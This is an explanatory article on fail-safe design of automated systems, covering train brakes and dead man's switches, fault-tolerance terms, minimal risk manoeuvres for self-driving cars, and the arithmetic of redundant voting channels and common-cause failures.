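# Fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems

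## What it means for an automated system to fail safely

Fail-safe design determines what a machine does when something in it breaks. Designers decide in advance whether the machine will stop, continue with reduced function, switch to a simpler controller or hand control to a person. A nineteenth-century train brake already used most of the same principles that engineers now apply to self-driving cars, aircraft, robots and software.

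### The air brake and the dead man's switch

In the first railway air brakes, the driver sent compressed air from the locomotive down a pipe to the brakes of each carriage, and more pressure meant more braking. When a train broke in two and tore the hoses apart, the air escaped and the brake was useless just when the loose carriages needed it, as the history site Railway Wonders of the World explains.

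George Westinghouse, the American engineer behind that brake, patented a safer one in 1872 that works the opposite way, applying the brakes when pressure in the pipe falls. Each carriage has its own reservoir of compressed air and a triple valve, which responds to the difference in pressure between the reservoir and the pipe. While the pipe is full, the brakes stay off. To slow down, the driver lets air out of the pipe, and the valve responds to the drop by pressing the brake shoes against the wheels. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes the same process in modern freight trains. A burst hose also lets air out of the pipe, so if a train breaks apart, the brakes come on in both halves without anyone having to notice the fault.

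The design works because damage triggers the brakes the same way a command does, through a loss of pressure. It also works because a standing train is usually safe, since signals keep other trains away and it doesn't need an engine to hold it up.

Stopping does not always leave a system safe. In February 2019, in extreme cold, a crew could not keep a 112-car grain train below the 15 mph limit on Field Hill, a steep descent in British Columbia, and applied the emergency brakes. The train stopped, but its brakes were held against the wheels by stored air, which leaks. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022), the cars delivered about 61% of their theoretical braking effort at the emergency stop and less than 40% some three hours later, when the train began to roll on its own. It reached 53 mph and derailed, killing the three members of the relief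 crew. The first crew had set retaining valves, which are meant to keep air in the brake cylinders, on 84 cars, but had not applied the hand brakes, which need no air.

A slow leak can empty a train's brake pipe without setting off the emergency brakes, because only a fast drop in pressure triggers them. Such a leak contributed to a runaway in July 2013, when a freight train parked unattended for the night at Nantes, Quebec, rolled about 7.2 miles towards the town of Lac-Mégantic and, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, reached 65 mph.

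A dead man's switch applies the brakes when the driver releases a control, just as Westinghouse's system applies them when air pressure is lost. The driver must hold a handle or pedal in position for the train to run. If the driver collapses, the pressure on the control should disappear, cutting the power and applying the brakes.

The weight of a collapsed driver can keep a deadman pedal set, so that the train does not stop. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power into a curve with a posted limit of 60 km/h. It overturned at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. According to the NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the commission found that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal set.

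The railway had known for more than fourteen years that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal down. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's report of a parallel safety investigation, quotes a November 1988 memo in which a driving instructor warned that his own legs were heavy enough to do this. The manufacturer replied in 1991 that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kg. The driver who died weighed about 118 kg. When the investigators measured the pedals of six trains, they found that it took 84 to 96 newtons to set a pedal but only 39 to 54 to keep it there. They also found wear marks under the driver's desk in all 29 of the randomly chosen cars they inspected. The marks were consistent with someone wedging a flag stick against the pedal to hold it, although maintenance staff may have made some of them.

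The usual remedy is a vigilance control, which requires a new action from the driver at intervals and brakes the train if none comes. A study for the commission concluded that such a device would have prevented this accident. The Ministry's investigators still did not consider it a complete substitute for the pedal, because on some routes a train could reach a dangerous speed within the shortest vigilance cycle.

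### Faults, failures and safe states

In engineering, a fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part, such as the burst hose or a pedal that sticks. It can lead to a failure, which is the loss of the service that the part or system should deliver. A fault can also remain in a machine for years without causing a failure, as the Waterfall pedal did. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering the service despite a fault.

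A safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptable. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) follows Hermann Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, in applying the term to the whole controlled object and not only to its computer. For example, a train can keep rolling after its control computer has shut down correctly. An emergency stop does not always achieve a safe state either. A self-driving car that stops on a motorway may have reached only a minimal risk condition, the least risky condition it could attain there, which can still be riskier than people would normally accept.

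### Five responses to a fault

Authors have used terms for what a system does after a fault, such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational", loosely. Stolte and colleagues, a group of German automotive engineers, surveyed the literature and listed 22 publications that used such terms without defining them and 20 that defined them, not always compatibly. Some authors call a car "fail-operational" if it keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a defined state and then ends normal operation, while others expect it to keep working as it did before the fault. Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service. Outside the car industry, one pair of authors reserved "fail-safe" for systems "designed not to fail", which is close to the opposite of the common meaning. A carmaker and a supplier could sign a contract for a fail-operational steering system with different products in mind.

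Stolte and colleagues propose a taxonomy that classifies systems by four criteria, considered in order: whether there is a fault, whether the system remains in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it performs as well as a healthy system should. They combine the criteria for safety and function into one number, *o(f)*, where *f* is the combination of faults present. This number is 1 if the system is in a safe state and working, 0 if it is in a safe state but not working, and −1 otherwise. The taxonomy then distinguishes among the systems that still work by comparing their available performance with their nominal performance.

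| Response | What happens on a fault | Condition in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | The full specified function continues | *o(f)* = 1, performance at or above nominal |
| Fail-degraded | The function continues at reduced performance | *o(f)* = 1, performance below nominal |
| Fail-safe | The function ends, and the system goes to a safe state and stays there | *o(f)* = 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | The system does not maintain a safe state | *o(f)* = −1 |
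| Fail-silent | A part gives no output rather than a wrong one | None: the taxonomy leaves the term out |

The *f* in the brackets matters because a label such as "fail-safe" holds for a given combination of faults, not for a machine as such. The air brake, for example, is fail-safe for a burst hose but not for a slow leak. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a label that holds under that assumption may not hold when two parts break together. To label an entire system, its designers would have to know every combination of faults that could arise, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

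### One steering system, five outcomes

Stolte and colleagues apply their terms to steer-by-wire, which has no steel column joining the steering wheel to the road wheels. A computer calculates how much torque the steering needs and divides it between two electric motors, A and B, which both push on the same rack. The numbers that follow are invented to make the cases easier to follow.

Suppose the steering needs up to 10 units of torque in either direction, and each of two motors can supply 10 on its own. Motor A develops a fault and pushes to the right with all 10 units, whatever the computer commands. Motor B can push left with 10, which only brings the total to zero. The car can no longer steer left under power, so the system has failed unsafely even though motor B still works.

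If motor A has a mechanism that cuts its torque to zero when it detects the fault, motor A no longer steers, but it also no longer opposes motor B, which can supply the full 10 units to each side alone. The motor is then fail-silent, which makes the steering fail-operational. A spare is worth its weight only if the failed part stops interfering, which is why designers of redundant systems care so much about fail-silence. Cutting the torque requires a way to recognise the fault, such as a vote between several computers.

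Two cheaper motors of 6 units each still exceed the 10 that the steering needs, but only 6 remain once A goes silent. The steering is then fail-degraded, provided that 6 units are enough to drive safely. They might well be, because steering takes the most effort when a car is standing still. This car could hold its lane but struggle to park.

Steer-by-wire is hard to make fail-safe in a moving car, because a car at speed is unsafe without steering. If both steering motors shut down in a bend, the vehicle has failed unsafely even though each motor behaved as designed. A stationary car can fail safely, since it can stay parked if a self-test before departure finds a fault in both motors. Conventional power steering can lose its electric assistance at any speed, and the driver can still steer through the steel column with more effort.

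Stolte and colleagues call the torque-free motor fail-safe. They drop "fail-silent" partly because the literature does not clearly separate the two terms, and partly because complete silence is hard to imagine in practice, because a part that normally sends a constant signal also conveys information when it stops. Both points are fair, but "fail-silent" is still useful for components. An engineer can check that a motor has no output by examining that motor alone, while whether it is safe depends on what motor B and the rest of the car are doing.

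The scheme has a theoretical foundation, but the paper acknowledges that nobody had yet validated it in the series development of a real vehicle. The paper also questions the scheme's premise that the faults of a complex system can be listed as separate items. A stuck motor fits such a list better than a brake that gradually weakens as the temperature drops further below freezing.

### Who or what takes over

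The fallback is whatever takes over when the normal automation cannot continue. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation by level, and the fallback shifts from the driver to the system between levels 2 and 4. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver supervises throughout and must step in when needed, with or without a warning. At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but is still the fallback and must resume control when the system requests it. At level 4, the system is its own fallback. It must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without human help, at least within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for.

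A car's level of automation determines what its hardware must do to fail safely. A level 2 system can in principle switch itself off, because someone is already watching. A level 3 system has to keep driving while the person looks up and works out what is going on. A level 4 system needs working steering and brakes until the end of its fallback manoeuvre, so some of its parts must be fail-operational or fail-degraded for the car as a whole to be fail-safe.

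In the level 4 design that Stolte and colleagues describe, the main driving software plans the normal route during normal operation and also keeps an emergency path ready, with a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main software fails, a separate, simpler function named Safe Halt stops the car along that path. Safe Halt does not need to understand the full traffic scene. An independent set of sensors supplies a list of obstacles in the corridor ahead, and Safe Halt adjusts the speed to avoid them. In the taxonomy's notation, the main software can score −1 while the car scores 0. For this to work, the selector that switches between the two planners must itself be fail-operational. The path must also end in a safe state, which the paper assumes but does not prove.

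Control can also pass to a person, who needs both time to act and some reason to believe that action is needed. On the Waterfall train this was the guard, whom the railway counted as its other protection against a driver's collapse. He had an emergency brake valve but did not stop the train. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that guards' training did not include how to recognise and stop a speeding train, and that some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver on anything.

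The remaining option is to stop without handing over control, as with the burst hose. This requires the least from a person or backup controller, but the machine needs somewhere it can acceptably stand still and something to hold it there. Designers often make stopping the last step in a sequence, in case a person or backup controller does not respond. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so until it lands, control can pass only to a simpler machine or a person.

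## How a safe state is chosen and how its risk is reckoned

### Machines that cannot simply stop

An industrial robot arm is one of the easier machines to stop. It works behind a fence on a fixed base, and its joints usually have spring-loaded brakes that close when the current fails, so a power cut locks the arm in place. Designers still have to consider what the arm is doing when it stops. If it has pinned someone against a fixture, stopping keeps the person pinned, and a magnetic gripper that loses power drops its load. A fast, heavy arm often brakes with its motors first and cuts the power once it is still, because this makes its path more predictable.

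A two-legged robot falls when its power is cut, because it balances by constantly correcting its posture with its motors. It may land on the person who pressed the emergency stop. Before the power is cut, it needs to make a controlled movement, such as kneeling, which requires working motors and a working balance controller. If the balance controller has failed, the robot may be unable to reach a safe state, and the only protection left is to keep people further away than it can fall.

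Stopping an insulin pump is safe only for a limited time. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the sensible response to a serious fault is to stop delivery and sound an alarm. But pumps normally supply only fast-acting insulin, which wears off within hours. A person with type 1 diabetes who then gets none can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, before the next morning. For the stopped pump to be a safe state overnight, the alarm has to wake someone who has an insulin pen.

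The grain train on Field Hill was in a similar position, standing still while its brakes slowly leaked. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) defines risk in a way that covers such cases well, as the likelihood of getting from the current state to one of a specified set of undesired events. Under this definition, whether a machine is safe depends on what is likely to happen next, so nobody can tell from a snapshot.

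A car can stop almost anywhere, but if it stops on a motorway it may be in the path of drivers approaching at over 100 km/h. An aeroplane that loses an engine has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may take hours over an ocean, and its controls and remaining engine have to last that long.

A small multirotor drone also needs working motors to stay airborne, and its designers usually give it an ordered series of fallbacks.

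| Step | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Hover | Working motors, a working flight controller and enough battery, plus a position fix from satellites or cameras; without the fix, the drone drifts with the wind |
| Return to the take-off point | Everything that hovering needs, plus a correct record of that point, a clear path at the chosen height and enough battery to fly there against the wind |
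| Land on the spot | Enough thrust for a controlled descent, a height measurement that works near the ground, and ground below that is free of people and water |
| Release a parachute | A trigger that works without the flight computer, motors that have stopped turning, and enough height for the canopy to open |

The drone's first fallback depends on what has failed. If it has only lost its radio link, it can hover for a few seconds in case the link comes back and then fly home. If its battery is failing, it should land at once, because hovering uses energy it needs for the descent. An ordinary four-rotor drone that loses a motor may have only the parachute left, and if it is too low for the canopy to open, it has no fallback. The parachute needs the fewest working parts, but once it opens, the drone cannot control where it lands.

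### The time limit for a reaction

A fallback also has to begin in time. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic faults, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time between a fault and the hazardous event that would follow if nothing intervened. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the time to detect and confirm the fault, plus the time to enter the safe state, must be less than this interval.

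*t*(detection) + *t*(reaction) < *t*(fault to hazard)

The definition in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) uses a minimum on the right-hand side. This matters because a fault may occur at the worst moment, such as in a bend at full speed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steering fault on a motorway would push a car out of its lane after 500 milliseconds. The monitor, which switches from the normal controller to a fallback when it detects a fault, checks the steering every 50 milliseconds and acts after three bad readings in a row, so detection takes up to 150 milliseconds. Shutting off the faulty motor and shifting its work to a second one takes another 200. The total is at most 350 milliseconds, so the car stays in its lane. If the engineers then require seven bad readings in a row to reduce spurious trips, in which the monitor switches to the fallback when nothing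 is wrong, detection takes up to 350 milliseconds. The total can then reach 550, and the car can leave its lane before the second motor takes over.

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* explains that a function spread over many small computers loses time passing messages between them. Moving the work to one central computer shortens the delay, but that computer becomes a single point of failure, so it needs its own redundancy.

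*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes an automated driving system in which each safety goal has its own time interval. The system must switch from normal to fallback driving within that interval, but it need not complete the fallback manoeuvre, since a car cannot reach the hard shoulder in half a second. Fallback driving needs only the second-lowest of the standard's four integrity grades, because slowing down already limits the risk. The logic that chooses between normal and fallback driving needs the highest grade, since a wrong or late choice would make a good fallback useless.

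Some systems leave no time to react to a failure. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) describes an example system whose safe state is "no current feed through actuator". The system can tolerate a wrong current for zero seconds, because even a brief one counts as dangerous. No monitor can react that fast, so the circuit has to prevent a single failure from letting current through. The order of failures therefore matters. If the microcontroller fails while its watchdog (a circuit that checks on the processor) and its cut-off switch still work, the analysis assumes that they disable the system. If either of them has already failed dangerously, the same microcontroller failure can let the current through.

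### What makes a stopping place acceptable

Once the car has switched to its fallback, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. The two simplest types in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. More complex manoeuvres end on the hard shoulder, beyond the next exit or in a parking spot. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists all three among the possible end states in a UN working text.

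The usual rule of stopping when in doubt assumes that less motion means less risk. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that it also assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They accept the first assumption for a mechanical failure, or for sensors degraded by bad weather. The second is weaker, because whether traffic can adapt depends on where the car stops, and a car that brakes without checking its surroundings does not choose where that is. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count a manoeuvre as a "minimal risk manoeuvre" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its environment, although such a manoeuvre, like any other, can still end in a minimal risk condition.

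After a total electrical failure, for instance from a lightning strike, a car can't analyse anything. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues designed an emergency stopping system for this case. Full braking may cause a rear-end collision or a skid, and they argue that any other constant braking profile also carries considerable risk. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) explains that, while the electrical system works, the car keeps calculating a brake pressure that suits the current situation and holds it ready for release if the system fails.

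Ackermann's review of earlier work also shows that engineers disagree about where a car should stop. Hörwick (2011), writing about driver assistance, allowed only a stop in the car's own lane, with braking gentle enough not to surprise the traffic behind, because he considered a lane change too complex in an emergency. Reschka and Maurer (2015) wanted the car to leave the flow of traffic wherever other vehicles are much faster. They also required that it not block other road users, especially emergency vehicles, and that drivers be able to see it from far enough away. Leonhardt (2018) asked designers to consider the risk of getting to the stopping place, which concerned Hörwick, the risk of waiting there, which concerned Reschka and Maurer, and what the damaged car can still do.

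Even the hard shoulder carries some risk. Stolte, Reschka and colleagues worked on an unmanned vehicle to protect mobile road works on the hard shoulders of German motorways, because the crews of manned protective vehicles face an increased risk of accidents.

A single label for the many possible end states is not much help. A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes its author's proposal, made years earlier, for a hierarchy of conditions that depend on the circumstances. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, also argue for hierarchies, because a car can degrade in many different ways. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary in *Automated vehicles* (2026), Gyllenhammar and colleagues consider a minimal risk condition acceptable only if the assessment includes how often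 the car performs manoeuvres to reach it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

### Lane or shoulder

A simple formula brings these quantities together. It is an illustration and does not come from Gyllenhammar and colleagues:

risk per hour of driving = *n* × (*m* + *r* × *T*)

Here *n* is the number of stops per hour of driving, *m* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *r* is the risk per minute of standing in that position, and *T* is the number of minutes until the car leaves it. "Risk" means the probability of a serious collision, and the numbers that follow are invented.

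Suppose that a car stopped in its motorway lane runs a risk of 0.00001 a minute and, for simplicity, that braking in the lane adds no risk. On the shoulder the risk is 0.000001 a minute, but crossing traffic to get there adds a one-time risk of 0.00002.

| Time until the car is clear | Risk of a stop in lane | Risk of a stop on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.00002 | 0.000022 |
| 20 minutes | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
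| 60 minutes | 0.0006 | 0.00008 |

After 2 minutes the two options are nearly equal in risk, and after 20 the shoulder is five times safer. They break even at about 2.2 minutes (0.00002 ÷ 0.000009), when the risk avoided by being on the shoulder equals the risk added by the manoeuvre.

The car has to choose where to stop before it knows how long it will wait, so it should compare the risks using the average wait, not the typical one. Suppose nine stops out of ten last a minute because the software restarts, and the tenth lasts an hour because a recovery truck has to come. Most stops are then shorter than the break-even time, but the average wait is 6.9 minutes. For a wait of that length, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 0.000069 and going to the shoulder about 0.000027. Unless the car can tell early which kind of stop it faces, it should always head for the shoulder.

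How often a car stops can matter more than where it stops. A car that stops on the shoulder for 20 minutes once in 1,000 hours adds 0.00000004 to the risk of each hour of driving. Another car that always stops in its lane, also for 20 minutes, but only once in 10,000 hours, adds half as much, even though each of its stops is more dangerous. Spurious trips therefore affect safety as well as comfort, since each one exposes a car with no fault to the risks of the manoeuvre and the wait.

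Someone has to set a limit on risk before either car can be judged safe enough. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) expresses this limit as a budget, with an acceptable frequency of incidents for each class of severity. The risk from stops and the risk from ordinary driving would together have to fit within that budget.

The harder problem is to find real values for *m* and *r*. Ackermann wants planners to combine the risk of the manoeuvre with that of the final position, but wrote in 2023 that the metrics for assessing either were still lacking. A constant risk per minute is also a simplification. The first seconds stopped in a lane are probably more dangerous than the tenth minute, because following drivers have not yet reacted, and the risk may rise again if the car is still there after dark. The formula also counts only collisions. ISO 26262 defines harm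 as injury or damage to people's health, as Stolte and colleagues note, and a stopped car can cause such harm without a collision by holding up an ambulance.

### Leaving the stop

*T* depends on what happens after the car has stopped. Wolfgang Kröger, a risk researcher at ETH Zurich, and Leon Johann Brettin, an engineer at TU Braunschweig, found that most publications cover events only until the car stops. Their manuscript, submitted to a journal, deals with privately owned cars that drive themselves on approved roads. They assume that a remote operator has to decide what the stranded car does next.

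What the operator can do depends on why the car stopped, and Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 possible reasons into three groups. The first is driving failures within the operational design domain, from a hardware fault or a lost radio link to local fog and objects on the road. The second is cars that have reached or crossed the limits of that domain. The third is anything the designers did not consider, such as a combination of events they had dismissed as too improbable, or a change in conditions that no update covered. The boundaries between the groups are not very sharp. A car stopped by a fog bank counts as a driving failure, though from the roadside it would look just like a car that had reached the limit of its domain, and misbehaving passengers appear in two of the groups.

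The operator first runs a health check to see whether the cause of the stop has gone. If the rain has passed or the software has restarted properly, the car may be able to rejoin the traffic. If the fault is still there, someone has to get the car off the road. A partial failure falls between these cases. Kröger and Brettin give the example of a car that has lost the redundancy of its internal power supply. The car may still drive well, but a second fault could leave it without power while it is moving.

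The operator then has three options: leave the car where it is, move it to a safer place, or send it back into traffic. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, there is a strong reason to move it at least to the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin describe several ways moving it could make things worse. The connection to the operator could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve and stop in the next lane, where it would be in even more danger. Other drivers could also be confused when the car pulls away, because by then they expect it to stay put.

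Using the same invented numbers, suppose a car in a motorway lane would have to wait another 20 minutes. The risk of staying is 0.0002. The risk of moving to the shoulder and waiting there is 0.00004 if the car is healthy. If damaged steering makes the manoeuvre ten times as risky, the risk of moving rises to 0.00022, and the car should stay in the lane. The result of the health check can therefore reverse the decision even when the road and traffic are the same.

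A car stopped on a motorway shoulder is usually in the least risky place available, and to rejoin the traffic it has to accelerate into a fast stream. Kröger and Brettin think an operator may reasonably leave a car there even when it works again. In towns and on country roads, they expect the difference in speed to be smaller and drivers to be more used to stopped vehicles. A car at the side of such a road can normally wait for a person to collect it, but one that blocks a lane should still move if it safely can.

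To see where such decisions lead, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and drew a tree of yes-or-no questions for each of five reasons for stopping. In most cases the car could start its manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because that seemed less risky than staying where it was. These findings are informed judgement. The trees show which situations can arise but not how often, because the questions have no probabilities attached, and the risk levels in their diagram of the operator's options are only illustrative.

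The operator learns about the stranded car mainly from the car itself, including the sensors that may have caused the stop. The operator may also be looking after several vehicles, and may suddenly have to make a difficult decision after hours with little to do. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, though fewer as they gain experience. They find it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error leaves the hardest cases to a human. A better driving system could check its own condition and propose a way out, which they consider feasible, but they expect outside help to remain indispensable while such cars are new.

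The rules give the operator little guidance. Under the EU regulation that Kröger and Brettin examined, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. They found no detailed specification of how the car should then return to traffic, and nothing on what to do if the cause persists. Partial failures are also unregulated. The operator most needs an answer when a car has a lasting fault in a motorway lane, and the rules don't cover that case.

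The operator may have only unacceptable options, because the car is in too dangerous a place to stay and too badly damaged to move. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this through the operational design domain. A car would be allowed to drive itself only where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end at an acceptable level of risk, even if it could handle normal driving elsewhere. This rule could bar a working car from driving itself on a long stretch of motorway without a hard shoulder.

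## The arithmetic of redundant channels and voting

If a machine cannot simply stop after a fault, engineers give it redundant channels, each of which can do the job alone. How much safety an extra channel adds depends partly on how the system combines the channels, but mostly on whether one cause can disable them all.

### Comparing, voting and switching over

In the simplest arrangement, two channels calculate the same output, and a comparator cuts the output if they differ by more than a set tolerance. The comparator can't identify which channel is wrong, so the pair stops working. The pair is called fail-silent because it shuts down instead of passing on a wrong value, which is enough for a machine that can safely stop.

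With three channels, the machine can keep operating after one fails. A voter passes on the majority answer, or the middle one of three numbers, so a single wrong channel has little effect. The system can also identify the faulty channel by its disagreement with the other two, and disconnect it. The remaining two then work as a comparing pair and stop their output if they disagree. The scheme fails if two channels fail in the same way at the same time, because they then outvote the healthy one.

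Four channels can form two self-checking pairs. One pair controls the machine while the other runs alongside it. If the two channels of the active pair disagree, that pair goes silent and the standby pair takes over. This uses one more channel than voting does, but the pairs can sit in different parts of the vehicle with separate power supplies.

Any part that the channels share can defeat the redundancy if it fails. For instance, a broken voter can spoil the output of three healthy channels. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions a power plant where a communication hub failed. The spare processor could not take over without the hub, and the turbine shut down.

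### Missed trips and spurious trips

Channels can also vote on whether to trip the system into its fallback. In a nuclear plant, for example, the protection system trips the reactor by shutting it down. A "two-out-of-three" system trips when at least two of its three channels signal for it.

Let *p* be the probability that a channel fails to demand a trip when the plant needs one, and *s* the probability that it wrongly demands one in a given month. The formulas below assume that the channels are independent and, for simplicity, that a false demand lasts until the end of the month, so that two in the same month overlap.

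A one-out-of-two system misses a trip only if both channels fail, which has probability *p*². But either channel can cause a spurious trip on its own, so the probability of a spurious trip is 2*s* − *s*², or about 2*s* for small *s*.

In a two-out-of-two system, both channels must demand the trip. A failure in either one can block it, so the probability of a missed trip is about 2*p*. A spurious trip requires false demands from both channels and has probability *s*².

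A two-out-of-three system misses a trip if at least two channels fail. Each of the three possible pairs fails while the third channel works with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three channels fail with probability *p*³. The total probability of a missed trip is therefore 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*² when *p* is small. The same reasoning gives about 3*s*² for spurious trips.

The numbers in this table use invented values, *p* = 0.0001 and *s* = 0.001.

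| Scheme | Missed trip | Value | Spurious trip | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *p* | 0.0001 | *s* | 0.001 |
| One-out-of-two | *p*² | 0.00000001 | 2*s* | 0.002 |
| Two-out-of-two | 2*p* | 0.0002 | *s*² | 0.000001 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3*p*² | 0.00000003 | 3*s*² | 0.000003 |

With two channels, a designer can make either missed trips or spurious trips much rarer, but only by making the other about twice as common. A third channel largely removes this trade-off. Two-out-of-three voting misses three times as many trips as one-out-of-two, but its spurious trips are more than 600 times rarer.

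The harm from a spurious trip depends on the machine. The Norwegian offshore industry's calculation method, which Lundteigen (2007) presents, counts both the time when a safety function would not work on demand and the production lost to spurious trips. On an oil platform, a spurious trip mainly costs money, but in a self-driving car it is also a safety problem.

Spurious trips were common in early digital equipment. In a count of 62 digital failures at US nuclear plants from 1990 to 1993, which the NRC report reproduces, 24 led to spurious trips or activations and 7 to a loss of monitoring or control. For 2016 to 2023, Liu and Ma attribute 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips to digital failures. Some of those trips may have been justified, since a faulty feedwater controller can disturb the water level enough to require a trip.

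### Failures with a common cause

The figure of 0.00000003 for two-out-of-three voting holds only if the channels fail independently. Three channels of the same make, in the same room and maintained by the same technician, probably don't. A flood, a bad batch of parts or a wrong calibration can disable all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The usual way to account for shared causes of failure is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from such causes. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes how the model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ. The same split works for the probability *p*.

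Suppose β is 5%. The common part is then 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, and in this model it defeats all three channels however they vote. That is over a hundred times the 0.00000003 from independent failures. The two would be equal if β were 3*p*, or 0.03%.

With a β of 5%, identical channels beyond the second add almost no protection. Going from one channel to a one-out-of-two pair cuts the probability of a missed trip from 0.0001 to about 0.000005. Adding a third channel, in a one-out-of-three system, reduces that probability by only about 0.2%, though it would reduce it by a factor of 10,000 if failures were independent. No number of identical channels can improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β, which here is 20.

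The model is too pessimistic about larger groups, because a common cause doesn't always reach every channel. A Norwegian offshore handbook, which the NRC report summarises, therefore multiplies the common part by a factor that depends on the voting scheme. The factor is 1 for one-out-of-two, 0.5 for one-out-of-three and 0.3 for one-out-of-four. With this correction, a third channel halves the risk, which is still far less than a 10,000-fold reduction. The factor is 2 for two-out-of-three, because disabling any two of the three channels is enough to prevent a trip. The example system would then miss a trip with probability 0.00001.

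The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. Hassan and Vesely's 1998 study of a digital system that starts emergency cooling, also in the NRC report, tried three values of β because no suitable data existed. The probability that the system was unavailable rose almost in proportion to β, from 0.0000017 at 1% to 0.000019 at 10% and 0.000042 at 20%.

Field data suggest that the customary values are too low, at least for some equipment. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures as independent or dependent. They recommended betas of 11 to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5 to 7% in the industry's handbook. With a beta of 15%, the common part in the example rises to 0.000015. The installations also varied widely. Some had no common-cause failures in certain groups of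 equipment, while others had far too many, so a beta for a type of valve may be a poor estimate for the valves on a particular platform.

### Identical software and different designs

Corrosion usually reaches one channel before the next, so a self-test can find the first failure while the other channels still work. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, therefore uses a lower beta for failures that diagnostics can detect. Identical copies of a program give no such warning, because copies that receive the same input run the same instructions and fail together. Alvarado and Arndt (2019) write that the US regulator recognised this danger when microprocessor-based safety systems first came into American nuclear plants in the 1980s.

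The NRC report reviews work by Nordic researchers, who set β to 1.0 for software modules with identical functions and inputs. The common part is then all of *p*, so twenty copies are as likely to fail as one. Running the program on several processors still protects against a broken processor, but not against a bug. The same bug can also stop a fleet of vehicles at once.

Voting cannot correct an error that every copy of a learned model makes. If three copies of a pedestrian detector receive the same image and all miss the pedestrian, they agree on the wrong answer. Giving each copy its own camera may help in a borderline case, but probably not when the pedestrian is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data. Separately trained models can also miss that pedestrian if they learned from the same data.

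A model also can't reliably check itself. In *GURU*, a description of their company's automation system, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's confidence shares every blind spot of the model, and that a second model used as a reviewer often has the same training lineage. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often two such models fail on the same case, which is the number a designer would need in place of β.

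The usual defence against common-cause failures is design diversity, which means building the channels with different algorithms, processors or sensors, preferably using separate teams. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) calls it the primary means of eliminating and reducing them. But most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software, according to *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), which deals with instrumentation and control (I&C) in nuclear plants.

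One reason for that is presumably cost, since someone has to build, test and maintain every design. Diverse channels are also harder to compare. Two correct programs may give slightly different answers, so the comparator needs a wider tolerance, which lets small errors through.

The benefit can still be large even if the second design is worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main channel fails with probability 0.0001, a cruder channel of a different design fails with probability 0.001, and only 1% of the main channel's failures affect both. In a one-out-of-two system, shared failures contribute 0.000001 to the probability of missing a trip and independent failures add about 0.0000001, for a total of 0.0000011. Two identical copies of the better channel, with a β of 5%, would miss a trip with probability 0.000005, which is more than four times as high.

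The 1% is the weak point of this calculation. Different designs may still contain the same mistake, and in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Designers may also not know what their channels have in common. The NRC report describes control relays for emergency diesel generators. Years after installation, the relays turned out to contain software, and until then nobody had considered that a bug might disable them together.

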